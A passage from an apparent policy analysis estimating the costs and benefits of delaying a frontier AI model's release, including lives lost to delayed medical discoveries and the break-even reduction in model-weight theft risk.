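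Delaying a model's medical benefits could matter more than the lost profit. If its discoveries would eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year, delaying them all by six weeks would mean about 11,500 more deaths, nearly as many as the 12,000 a year that Righetti's AI scenario adds. This assumes that every later step is also delayed by six weeks, but a new drug spends years in trials, and another company's model might make the same discovery in the meantime. Delay also means that defenders have to wait to find flaws with the new model, as do attackers.

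Governments can also delay or cut off access to models, even those with strong safeguards. According to Halstead and Righetti, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards, but suspended it for all users after an American export-control directive in June 2026.

Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect its model's weights, so the delay's value depends on the harm that a theft could cause. Suppose a model was stolen and published, adding $10 billion a year in worm losses and, by Righetti's estimate, $100 billion a year in biological risk. If an equivalent model would have appeared six months later anyway, the theft would cost $55 billion on average. To break even, a delay that cost the full $3.5 billion would have to lower the chance of such a theft by about 6 percentage points, while one that cost $500 million would have to lower it by less than 1 point.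 Nearly all of this benefit comes from the biological estimate, so if would-be attackers are a tenth as common as Righetti assumes, the reduction would have to be about five times as large. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so preventing that kind of theft would reduce these losses less.
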